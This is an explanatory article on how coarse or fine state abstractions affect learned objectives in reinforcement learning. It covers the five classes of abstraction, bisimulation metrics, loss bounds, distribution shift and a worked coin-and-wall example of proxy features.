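# Coarse or fine: choosing the level of abstraction at which learned values are represented

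## Coarse and fine representations of an objective

A machine that learns a goal from examples or feedback must express that goal in terms of some description of the world. The description may be detailed enough to distinguish almost every situation from every other, or coarse enough to treat many situations as one. Situations with the same description always receive the same score. The level of detail therefore determines in advance which situations the machine can rank above others, and it also affects how the machine handles situations absent from its training.

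*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, illustrates the problem with a bag for an art class. A person shows a robot how to pack the bag by putting a paintbrush in it. The robot's learned objective, meaning whatever the trained system pursues or scores highly, could be "pack paintbrush" or "pack art supplies", and the demonstration is consistent with both. At the next class, the table holds some molding clay and a dish scrubber that looks like the brush. An objective tied to the brush itself gives no guidance about the clay, one tied to appearance favors the scrubber, and only one tied to the purpose of the objects favors the clay. The paper tests a remedy on robot arms, but the more general question is whether a coarse or a fine description keeps a learned objective correct when the world no longer matches the training data.

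### States, rewards and values

Most of the precise work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect reward. Its standard model of the world is the Markov decision process. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes this process as having a set of states (the possible configurations of the world), a set of actions, and a distribution over starting states. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

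Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state s under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Abel's example is a textbook grid four cells wide and three high, with one cell blocked. Entering the top right corner gives a reward of 1, entering the cell below it gives −1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The shortest route from the bottom left corner to the top right takes five moves, so if moves always succeed, the best policy gives the bottom left corner a value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The cell above it is one move closer and has a value of about 0.97. The two cells differ in value even though no single move from either gives a reward. A description that is adequate for judging immediate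 reward can therefore be inadequate for planning.

Abel takes the reward function as given, but the packing robot must estimate one from what the person does. The true reward here is the one the person intends, and the estimate may match it on every demonstration but differ elsewhere.

### What makes one description coarser than another

A state abstraction is a function that maps each detailed state of the world to an abstract state. Several detailed states may share one abstract state, so the function partitions the states into groups and treats each group as a single state. Abel illustrates this with a wide hallway that has an exit at the far end. The agent's position consists of its distance along the hall and its distance across it, but the distance across is irrelevant to getting out. Dropping it reduces a grid of N × M states to M states, one for each step along the hall, and the best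 route remains available. The same abstraction would be poor if the exit were a door in the side wall.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines an ordering of abstractions from fine to coarse, following earlier work by Li, Walsh and Littman. One abstraction is finer than a second if any two states grouped together under the first are also grouped together under the second. The second is then coarser and, unless the two are identical, also groups some states that the first keeps separate. The finest abstraction keeps every state separate, and the coarsest puts all states into one group.

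Between these extremes the order is only partial, so for many pairs of abstractions neither is coarser than the other. For example, describing people by age and describing them by height each merge pairs that the other separates. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a refinement order of this kind "'very' partial", because most abstractions may not be comparable under it. A single scale from fine to coarse therefore fits only special families of abstractions, such as those that Walsh, Li and Littman use in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, where a state is a list of features and an abstraction ignores some of them. Ignoring one more feature always gives a coarser abstraction, but ignoring a different feature instead usually gives one that the order cannot rank against the first.

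### Three places where the choice of detail arises

In systems that store an explicit reward function, the level of abstraction depends on the function's inputs. Amin and colleagues, for instance, compute the reward as a weighted sum of features such as the distance from the robot's gripper to each object. If no feature measures a property of the scene, that property cannot affect the reward, whatever weights the robot learns. But an engineer can read the list of features and check what is missing.

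Other systems store only a policy, typically a neural network whose inner layers respond alike to some inputs and differently to others. The network therefore groups states implicitly, and this grouping limits how the policy can act. Vereecken and colleagues prove that any policy that works through an abstraction must choose among actions with the same probabilities in all the states that the abstraction merges. A correct reward function does not settle how the policy groups states. In a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level, agents trained with a correct reward for reaching the coin learned to run to the end, and kept doing so after the designers moved the coin.

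The third place is language. People instruct systems in words, and systems can also put a goal into words for themselves. Amin and colleagues prompt a language model to summarize what a demonstrator wants, and contrast an abstract summary, "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics", with one specific to the instance, "avoid coffee above laptop". They warn that language models may vary the level of abstraction unpredictably from one summary to the next.

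A coarse vocabulary is different from a broad goal, though the two are easy to confuse when an objective is put into words. "Liquid" is a coarser concept than "coffee" because it merges coffee with tea, but a broader goal need not sort the world more coarsely. Amin and colleagues compare "pack art supplies" with the narrower "set aside painting supplies", which excludes the clay and the sketchbook. The broader goal groups the clay with the brush, as things to pack, while the narrower goal groups it with the dish scrubber, as things to leave on the table. Each goal merges a pair that the other separates, so neither is coarser in the defined sense.

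### Four ways the world can differ from training

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives everyday causes such as tastes in films changing with age, slang going out of use, and a hospital replacing an imaging device. Lyle also notes that robustness researchers typically have to state which type of shift they assume. For learned objectives, four types are worth distinguishing.

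The mildest kind of change is one of appearance, where the situation looks different but is the same in every respect that matters. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers agents that must cope with new settings without practice in them, uses driving as an example. Weather and time of day alter the car's sensor readings but not the road or the destination.

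A correlation that breaks after training is more treacherous. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies attributes that go together in training and vary independently later. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example, in which every square in the training set is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A model that should recognize shapes can score perfectly on this set by recognizing colors. Color is then a proxy, meaning a feature that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not afterwards.

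The third type involves new kinds of object, as when the robot encounters clay for the first time. Wiles and colleagues use the term "unseen data shift" when some value of an attribute has zero probability in training and a positive probability later. Their definition also requires training to include at least two values of the attribute, since otherwise a model cannot learn that the attribute makes no difference. They do not distinguish a new color from a new object, but the distinction matters for an objective. A brush with a green handle should get the old score, whereas a new object may deserve a high or low score, depending on what the person wanted.

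Finally, the dynamics may change, so that the same actions have different effects. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies physical properties such as gravity and friction while holding the reward function fixed. Such a shift can make it harmful to leave out a detail that was previously safe to omit. A robot can ignore whether the floor is wet as long as its wheels grip equally well on wet and dry floors. If the grip comes to differ, the robot needs to act differently on each, even though its goal is the same. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates this "dynamics generalisation" from "task generalisation", in which the reward function differs between training and testing. A learned objective failing under a shift is a different problem from the task changing, because the people involved want the same thing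 throughout.

Keeping the types apart matters in practice. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models with 19 methods and found that the best methods varied across datasets and shifts. Evidence that a representation holds up under a change of background is therefore weak evidence that it holds up when a correlation breaks.

### A coin, a wall and a background

A small example shows how the amount of detail and the type of shift interact. Suppose a state has three yes-or-no features: whether there is a coin here (C), whether the end wall of the level is here (W), and whether the background is new (B). These give eight possible states, written (C,W,B) with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true reward is C, so a state is worth 1 if it has the coin and 0 if not. Training includes only two of these states. An empty stretch of the level, (0,0,0), has reward 0, and the end of the level,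 (1,1,0), where the coin and wall appear together, has reward 1.

The learner groups states by the features it keeps and scores each group by its average reward in training. A group that did not appear in training has no score, and the table marks it with a dash.

| State (C,W,B) | True reward | Keeps C | Keeps W | Keeps C and W | Keeps C, W and B | Merges everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
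| (0,0,0), in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 0.5 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 0.5 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0.5 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0.5 |
| (1,1,0), in training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.5 |
| Result | | 8 right | 4 right, 4 wrong | 4 right, 4 without data | 2 right, 6 without data | 0.5 everywhere |

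For one sequence of increasingly coarse representations, the table supports the usual argument for coarseness. The number of correct scores rises from two with all three features to four with C and W, and to eight with C alone. Each time the learner drops a feature, its two training examples apply to more states. Vereecken and colleagues call these states the transfer cover, meaning the states of a new task whose abstract state the learner already met in the old one. The transfer cover also grows from two states to four to eight.

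The abstraction that keeps only W also has a transfer cover of eight, and half of its scores are wrong. If coarseness means the number and size of the groups, it is exactly as coarse as the abstraction that keeps only C, because both sort the eight states into two groups of four. The partial order does not rank them. Both fit the training data perfectly, but outside it they give opposite results whenever the coin and the wall are apart. There are 35 ways to divide eight states into two groups of four, and only one matches the true reward, so deciding how much detail to keep leaves open most of the question of which detail to keep.

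The shifts affect different columns. A new background by itself leads to (0,0,1) and (1,1,1), where only the learner that keeps all three features has no data. Training included only one background, so the condition in Wiles and colleagues' definition rules this case out. Separating the coin from the wall leads to (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), where the learner that keeps W is confidently wrong and the one that keeps both C and W has no data. The other two types of shift lie partly outside the table. If the level contained a banknote instead of the coin, the result would depend on whether the machine's detector for C responds to money or to round yellow things. If the floor became slippery, all eight rewards would stay the same, but the values of the states on the way to the coin would change.

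Merging everything looks robust because no shift increases its error, which is 0.5 on every state, in training and afterwards. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly cautions against judging systems only by the gap between training and test performance, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

### Merging errors and splitting errors

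The wrong and missing scores in the table come from two kinds of error. In a merging error, the objective treats two states as the same although their true reward or value differs. The learner that keeps W merges (0,0,0), an empty stretch, with (1,0,0), a stretch with a coin. In a splitting error, the objective treats two states differently because of an irrelevant detail. The learner that keeps all three features splits (1,1,0) from (1,1,1). It has a score for the first but none for the second, although only the background differs.

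The eight states form 28 pairs. The true rewards differ in 16 of them, where a merging error is possible, and are equal in the other 12, where a splitting error is possible.

| Features kept | Pairs merged despite different rewards (of 16) | Pairs separated despite equal rewards (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| W | 8 | 8 |
| C and W | 0 | 8 |
| C, W and B | 0 | 12 |

Too little detail produces only the first sort of pair, and too much detail produces only the second. Keeping the wrong detail produces both. The learner that keeps W cannot tell whether a coin is present, yet distinguishes two coinless states, (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), because only one of them has a wall.

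More data cannot correct the error from merging two states that should have different scores, because the learner must give both the same score. It can correct the error from separating two states that should have the same score, since enough examples of both will teach the learner to score them equally. With training data from all eight states, the learner that keeps every feature would be right everywhere. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) provides the nearest formal counterpart. It bounds the loss from using an abstraction by the sum of two terms, multiplied by a factor that grows as γ approaches 1. The first term, approximation error, measures how badly the groups misrepresent the states inside them, and more data does not reduce it. The second, estimation error, depends on how often the least visited combination of group and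 action occurs in the data, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. Larger datasets therefore favor finer abstractions.

That advice relies on Jiang and colleagues' assumption that every combination of state and action has some chance of entering the dataset, so that more data eventually fills every gap. The assumption fails under distribution shift. In the coin example, a million more copies of the two training states would not replace any of the dashes in the table.

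Unlike the table, a neural network does not leave blanks. It returns a number for any input, and Amin and colleagues point out that a reward function trained on paintbrushes may assign arbitrary values to states that contain molding clay. From the outside, these values look like any other score. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), a study that includes skin cancer images, separates correlation shifts from "diversity shifts", in which test samples show patterns that were absent from training. These correspond roughly to the table's wrong scores and dashes, respectively. The study's models learned the robust features even from heavily biased data, but still used the spurious ones when the test samples contained them. A trained network is therefore not limited to either C or W. It may contain both the right distinction and the wrong one, and how much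 it relies on each may vary from input to input.

The two training states don't favor C over W, so any preference between them has to come from outside the data, for example from the design of the learner or from what a person tells it. Alternatively, a better chosen example could distinguish them. If the state (1,0,0), a coin away from the wall, were added, the learner that keeps W would have rewards of 0 and 1 in the same group, and no single score could fit both. The learner that keeps C and W would go from four correct scores to six.

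## Theorems on which distinctions a representation can drop

The coin example was easy to judge because its table listed the true reward of every state. Anyone who knows a task's reward and dynamics can prove which differences between states an agent may ignore without acting worse. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted earlier abstractions into five classes, according to what two states must have in common to be merged.

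Most of the classes refer to the value of an action as well as the value of a state. Q^π(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Q\*(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that acts optimally after the first action. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q\*, and that Q\* is the state's optimal value.

### Five classes, from finest to coarsest

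The strictest class preserves the one-step model. Two states may share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group, a condition known as bisimulation. A looser class preserves the values of all policies, so merged states must have the same Q^π(s,a) for every action and policy. The next preserves only the optimal values, so merged states need to match only in Q\*(s,a). A still looser class preserves only the best action and its value, so it can merge states where the other actions differ in value. The loosest class preserves only the best action, so it can merge a state worth 1 with a state worth 0 if the same action is best in both.

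As Abel explains, each condition implies the ones after it, so an abstraction that preserves the one-step model also preserves everything later in the list. The looser classes allow more merging but do not require it, and the abstraction that keeps every state separate belongs to all five.

An agent can use an abstraction for planning or for learning. In planning, it knows the rewards and transition probabilities of the groups and computes the best policy from them. In Q-learning, it works without a model and keeps an estimate of Q for each group and action. After every step, it moves the estimate toward the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next group. Walsh and colleagues summarize what Li and colleagues proved about both.

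| What the abstraction preserves | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Values of all policies | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Optimal | May never settle, but its top-ranked actions are optimal |
| Best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

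These convergence results also require that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often and that the size of its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates these conditions and relies on the theorem for abstractions that preserve the optimal values.

The loosest class can go wrong by merging states in which the same action has different results. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, action a takes the agent from its first state to state 2a, and action b takes it to state 2b. From 2a, another a earns 0 and leads to state 3. From 2b, the same action earns 1 and leads to state 4. If an abstraction merges 2a and 2b, the result of a depends on how the agent arrived, and no single reward or transition probability is right for the group. A planner then has to average over the merged states with some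 choice of weights. When the abstraction preserves the one-step model, the weights make no difference because, for each action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

Averaging does harm when merged states share a best action but differ in value. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for no reward or right for a reward of 0.1. Each path ends in a room with a button. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, but it earns 1 in the left room and 0.2 in the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going right is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. An abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge the two rooms. Both paths then lead to the same group, so whatever average value the planner gives that group, the extra 0.1 makes going right look better. The agent goes right and gets a discounted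 return of 0.28 instead of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues point out that Q-learning on abstractions of this kind can give a suboptimal policy even with infinite data.

The optimal policy, to go left and press the button, remains available after the merge. Abel measures an abstraction's loss by the best policy it can express, so by that measure an abstraction that preserves the best action has no loss. But an agent that ranks its options by the merged values will not find that policy. Walsh and colleagues note that a policy search method, which looks for a good policy directly, might still find it. A system that stores its objective as scores can therefore need finer distinctions than one that stores only what to do.

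Averaging is less harmful when the merged states share both the best action and its value. The estimate for an inferior action may keep changing, because the action's value differs between the merged states and the mix of states the agent visits changes with its behavior. But no average of the inferior values can exceed the best action's shared value, so the best action still has the highest estimate.

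### Carrying an abstraction over to new tasks

The guarantees so far concern a single task. Walsh and colleagues asked whether an agent can derive an abstraction from source tasks and use it to learn faster in a new target task from the same distribution. Their General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA) transfers the abstraction but not the learned values, because earlier work had found that values depend heavily on the size of the problem.

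The agent solves each source task, computes an abstraction of the chosen class for it, and checks which features that abstraction needs. A feature is irrelevant if dropping it merges no states that the abstraction had kept separate. (The printed definition reverses this, apparently by mistake.) To be safe, the algorithm keeps every feature that was relevant in at least one source task, and it describes the target task using only those features. The measure of success is the expected time to find an optimal policy from scratch, divided by the expected time with transfer. A ratio above 1 is a speedup, and an agent that never finds an optimal policy scores 0.

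Walsh and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small grid world whose states have four features: X, Y, Color and Counter. Color and Counter each run from 0 to d − 1, where d varies by task. Besides moving, the agent can raise the counter by one, which always loses it 1 point, or raise the color by one, which loses it 1 point plus the color's number. Neither of these two actions is ever worth taking. The three coarsest classes keep different features.

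| What the abstraction preserves | Features kept | Growth in the number of states with d | Result in the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no abstraction) | X, Y, Color, Counter | d² | Optimal |
| Optimal values | Color, Y, X | d | Optimal, ratio at least 1 |
| Best action and its value | Y, X | None | Optimal, ratio at least 1 |
| Best action only | X | None | Suboptimal, ratio 0 |

With d = 100, each position on the grid corresponds to 10,000 states in the full description. Preserving the optimal values reduces this to 100, and preserving the best action with its value reduces it to 1. The abstraction that keeps only X is even smaller, but it merges positions that share a best action but differ in value, which is the same mistake as merging the two rooms.

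The right amount of detail depends on what the objective is for, as Color shows. Color affects only how many points the agent loses by taking an action it should never take, so an agent that always acts optimally can do without it. Dropping it is less safe for an agent that experiments or makes mistakes. Raising the color loses anywhere from 1 to d points, and without the Color feature the agent cannot tell a small mistake from a large one. Anyone who used the learned values to compare two imperfect plans would have the same problem.

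The transfer guarantees also require many source tasks. Walsh and colleagues warn that if the agent has seen few of them, or if the target task is rare, the selected features may be insufficient for an optimal policy. Suppose a feature matters in 5% of tasks. The probability that it matters in none of ten source tasks is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and in that case the algorithm drops it. With 100 source tasks, the probability is about 0.6%. This improvement depends on the target coming from the same distribution as the sources, so it does not protect against a shift to kinds of tasks outside that distribution.

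Features that always go together cause a different problem. In the coin example, the coin (C) and the wall (W) have the same value in both training states. If the source tasks contain only such states, C counts as irrelevant because W still separates the states, and W counts as irrelevant because C does, so the algorithm would drop both. Walsh and colleagues describe their feature selection as "very simplistic". A more careful version could keep one of the two, but choosing between them would require knowing which one influences the reward. This is the idea behind keeping only the reward's causal ancestors.

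### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact equality is a demanding condition, and in many tasks it allows no merging at all. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated a random decision process with 100 states and found that no two of them had identical optimal values. They therefore allow two states to share a group if, for every action, their optimal values Q\* differ by at most a tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that an agent following the best policy for the groups loses at most

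2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the true optimal policy, whatever state it starts from.

In the proof, merging shifts the values by at most ε at each step. These shifts add up, so the value of an action in the merged model lies within ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ) of its true value. When the agent compares two actions, it may overrate one by this amount and underrate the other by as much, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) on a single choice. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and taking the discounted sum of these losses multiplies the bound by a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), giving 2ε/(1 − γ)².

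No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, so the bound is trivial once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. For a discount factor of 0.9, this happens at ε = 0.05. Values then range from 0 to 10, so the theorem gives a nontrivial bound only if merged states agree to within half a percent of that range.

Actual losses depend on the task. Abel and colleagues first solved several small tasks, then merged states greedily and measured the value of the resulting policy. In a task where a taxi must collect and deliver passengers, raising ε to about 0.02 changed little. Between 0.02 and 0.025 the number of states fell without reducing value, and beyond that the value fell too. They attribute the sudden drop to the task, since the taxi earns nothing once a merge removes information it needs to complete its deliveries. In the random process, where many policies are close to optimal, value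 declined gradually as the states merged. An objective that depends on a single critical distinction therefore tolerates less coarseness than one with many acceptable outcomes.

Comparing states by their optimal values is also difficult in practice, because those values are what the agent is trying to find. It could instead compare states by their rewards and transition probabilities, which doesn't require solving the task first, but the guarantee is then much weaker. If rewards and transitions agree to within ε in a task with N detailed states, the bound of Abel and colleagues becomes 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 900 times the bound for states with similar optimal values.

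When an agent uses estimates of the optimal values, errors in those estimates loosen the bound on its loss. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the 2ε/(1 − γ)² bound to choosing the concepts an agent uses to describe its state, and adds four times the largest estimation error to ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, and estimates that are off by 0.01 add 8 to the bound. Better proofs may not make such bounds much tighter. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the loss per episode from treating each group of states as a single state, and proves that its bound is tight up to a constant factor.

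### Detail against data

The bounds for approximate merging improve as the groups become finer, so on their own they would always favor more detail. The case for coarseness comes from limited data, which the bound of Jiang and colleagues takes into account. Finer groups lower its approximation error (Appr), and coarser groups lower its estimation error (Estm). In full, with probability at least 1 − δ,

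loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ)² × (Appr + Estm)

Appr = ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ))

Estm = R_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(2GA/δ) / (2n) )

Here ε_R is the largest gap between a state's reward and the average reward of its group. ε_T is the corresponding gap for transitions, summed over the groups the agent might move to. R_max is the largest reward, G is the number of groups, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of samples for the group-action pair with the fewest.

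Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the largest reward is 1, there are 4 actions, and δ is 0.05. The agent has 4 million samples, spread evenly, and must choose between 100 groups and 10,000.

| | 100 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of group and action | 400 | 40,000 |
| Samples for each combination | 10,000 | 100 |
| Estimation error | 0.22 | 2.67 |
| Bound on the loss if approximation error is zero | 44 | 535 |

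The coarse abstraction has the smaller bound unless its approximation error exceeds the fine abstraction's by more than 2.45. This margin allows a lot of merging. With accurate rewards, the coarse abstraction could misplace about 27% of the probability when predicting the next group and still match the fine abstraction's bound. The agent would need about 590 million samples to reduce the fine abstraction's estimation error to 0.22.

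The example also shows why the advice needs care when the representation is meant to hold an objective. An error in the reward can add at most 1 to the approximation error, well short of 2.45. So as long as their transitions were accurate, the 100 groups would rank first by this bound even if they merged the highest-reward states with the lowest-reward ones, the worst possible merging error for a learned objective.

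Both bounds are far above 10, the largest possible value, so these figures don't predict the actual loss. Even with no approximation error, the agent would need about 77 million samples before the bound for 100 groups fell below 10. The comparison ranks the two options by their worst-case limits, so the abstraction with the lower bound may still perform worse in a particular task.

An agent usually does not know the approximation error either. Jiang and colleagues start with the coarse abstraction and switch to the finer one only if a statistical test finds a difference too large for limited data to explain. They prove that the chosen abstraction's bound is close to the lowest available, up to a factor that grows as γ approaches 1. The test also works for more than two candidates if each refines the one before. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026)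 presents an algorithm that splits some regions of the state space and merges others to reduce the estimated loss.

Jiang and colleagues' test requires each candidate abstraction to refine the previous one. It could therefore compare keeping C with keeping both C and W, but it could not handle the hardest choice in the coin example, between keeping C and keeping W, because neither refines the other. They leave extending the test to feature selection for future work.

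### When the agent starts somewhere new

All the results on single tasks assume that the agent is tested on the task it learned. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) extends the trade-off to an agent that starts from different states after training, while the rewards and dynamics stay fixed. Its example is the children's game of hot and cold, played on an infinite grid, where the agent observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and farther away in testing. An agent that had memorized the best move for each training position would have no move for the new ones. Eight abstract states, one for each of eight movement directions, are enough for near-optimal play at any distance.

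Their analysis gives a bound that is U-shaped in the number of abstract states. An agent with too few states cannot express the optimal policy, while one with too many meets states in testing that it rarely or never visited in training. In the game, an agent that remembered only its last one or two steps chose many more suboptimal moves than an agent that remembered four. The U shape depends on the assumption that every pattern of visits to the abstract states is equally likely, in both training and testing. Real shifts are seldom so uniform, and a designer who knew which states would become common could do better than the curve implies.

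Some errors do not depend on the number of abstract states. An abstract state may have different rewards or transitions in testing than in training, so that a policy that was optimal in training is wrong in testing. Mustakim and Lehnert put this error in a separate term, B, which their formula does not relate to the size of the abstraction. In the coin example, the learner that keeps only W makes this error once the coin has moved, but the equally coarse learner that keeps only C does not.

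### What the theorems take for granted

Every guarantee in this section applies to an agent that receives the correct reward, even if only as samples. A system that learns what to value has to infer the reward, and mistakes in the inferred reward can carry over into its abstraction. Suppose a learner has concluded from the coin example that walls are what matter. Under that reward, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) are equally good, and if coins do not affect how the agent moves, even the strictest of the five classes allows it to drop C. The theorems then guarantee the best possible policy for reaching walls, but they do not limit the loss in true reward. Even if the designers later correct the reward, it cannot favor coins in a representation that no longer records them.

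The data must also cover the states that the agent meets later. The bound of Jiang and colleagues becomes infinite if any group-action pair has no samples. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to estimate a policy's performance from data that another policy collected, measures coverage over groups when the abstraction preserves the policy's values. The data then need not include every state inside a group. The learner that keeps W has samples in both of its groups, so its data appear sufficient by this standard. But W does not preserve the values, and the learner cannot detect this from the two training states.

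## Theorems on what survives a change of environment

An abstraction that works in one environment can fail in another that differs only in lighting or camera angle. The rule for merging states carries over only if it does not depend on how the states look. Bisimulation, the strictest of the five classes, meets this condition because it compares states only by their rewards and by where actions lead.

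### Bisimulation and the distance between states

In symbols, any two states s and t in the same group of a bisimulation must satisfy two conditions for every action a:

R(s,a) = R(t,a)

P(G | s,a) = P(G | t,a) for every group G

R is the reward, and P(G | s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a state in group G. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes neither the reward nor the effects of the robot's actions, so two states that differ only in wallpaper can share a group.

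A task usually has many bisimulations, including a single coarsest one, which drops every detail that can never affect reward, whatever the agent does. Any coarser grouping would merge states that differ in reward or in where their actions lead. This makes the coarsest bisimulation a natural candidate for the right level of detail, although an agent that always acts optimally can manage with less. In the coin example, if the wall and the background don't affect where the agent finds coins, the coarsest bisimulation groups the eight states by C alone.

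Because exact equality is such a demanding condition, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero for states that satisfy both conditions and small for states that nearly do:

d(s,t) = max over a of [ (1 − c) × |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + c × K(s,t,a) ]

The constant c, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the future counts. K is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states after action a. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from state u to state v is d(u,v). So d appears on both sides of the formula, but in a short task one can calculate it backward from the end.

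Suppose an agent stands on one of two ledges and can only jump. From the first ledge it lands on a coin with probability 0.8, and from the second with probability 0.3. Otherwise it lands on empty ground. On its next step it earns 1 if it is on the coin and 0 if not, and the level ends. Let c be 0.9. The coin and the empty ground differ in reward by 1 and lead to the same place, so their distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The ledges have the same immediate reward. Turning one landing distribution into the other means moving 0.5 of the probability between coin and ground, at a cost of 0.1 per unit. The distance between the ledges is therefore

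0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.045

Painting one of the ledges would not change this figure.

The metric also limits differences in value. If c is at least as large as the discount factor γ, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − c). With γ at 0.9, the ledges are worth 0.72 and 0.27, and the difference of 0.45 is exactly 0.045/0.1. For merging, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues give a second bound. If every state in a group lies within ε of a common center, merging changes the optimal value of a state by at most

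2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

When c equals γ, this bound has the same form as that of Abel and colleagues and is similarly loose. Merging the two ledges gives an ε of 0.0225 and a bound of 4.5, although scoring both at their average would be wrong by only 0.225. If a neural network estimates the distances, its largest error adds to ε, so an error of 0.01 raises the bound by 2.

The maximum over actions is hard to compute from images, so Zhang, McAllister and colleagues train their method to compare states only under the agent's current policy. This can merge states that need different actions. Suppose a coin lies to the left in one state and to the right in another, and the policy collects it in both. The two states then have the same rewards and the same future, so their distance is zero. With the maximum, the distance is positive, because going left earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The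 proof of the merging bound relies on an earlier theorem about the version with the maximum, and this example shows that the bound fails without the maximum.

### Environments that share hidden states

A block Markov decision process, or block MDP, is a model of environments that look different but work in the same way. The agent sees only an observation that the hidden state generates, such as a camera image. The environments have the same hidden states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, but they differ in how states generate observations, as when someone moves a robot's camera.

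The name refers to the assumption that only one hidden state can produce each observation, so the observations divide into blocks, one for each state. An ideal abstraction would map every observation to the state that produced it. If two states with different values could produce the same observation, no function of the observation could give the correct value for both.

Even when environments share hidden states, transfer can be arbitrarily hard if their observations have nothing in common, as Zhang, Lyle and colleagues note. They concentrate on a more tractable case, in which an observation is a list of variables. Some of these make up the state, and the rest are noise, such as the background. The noise may behave differently in each environment, as long as it never affects the reward. The model therefore covers changes of appearance and correlations with irrelevant features that later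 stop holding, but not changes in the task's dynamics, such as a floor that becomes slippery.

### The causal ancestors of the reward

One can find an abstraction that works in every environment of such a family by starting with the variables that directly determine the reward. One then adds every variable that influences their later values, then every variable that influences those, until there are none left to add. These variables are the reward's causal ancestors. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that an abstraction that keeps exactly these variables is a bisimulation in every environment of the family.

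Besides the block assumption, the theorem requires that variables at one time step affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next. Each environment must also arise from an intervention on a single observed variable. In outline, the proof is that two states that agree on all the ancestors have the same reward, since the reward depends on nothing else. They also have the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values, because anything that influenced those values would itself be an ancestor. These are the two conditions for a bisimulation, and they hold whatever the other variables do.

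CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, shows why the set must extend beyond the variables in the reward. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward. But a pole leaning five degrees may be falling or swinging back upright, so predicting the total reward also requires the velocities of the cart and the pole. An abstraction that keeps only the variables in the reward is too coarse because it merges states that have the same immediate reward but different values.

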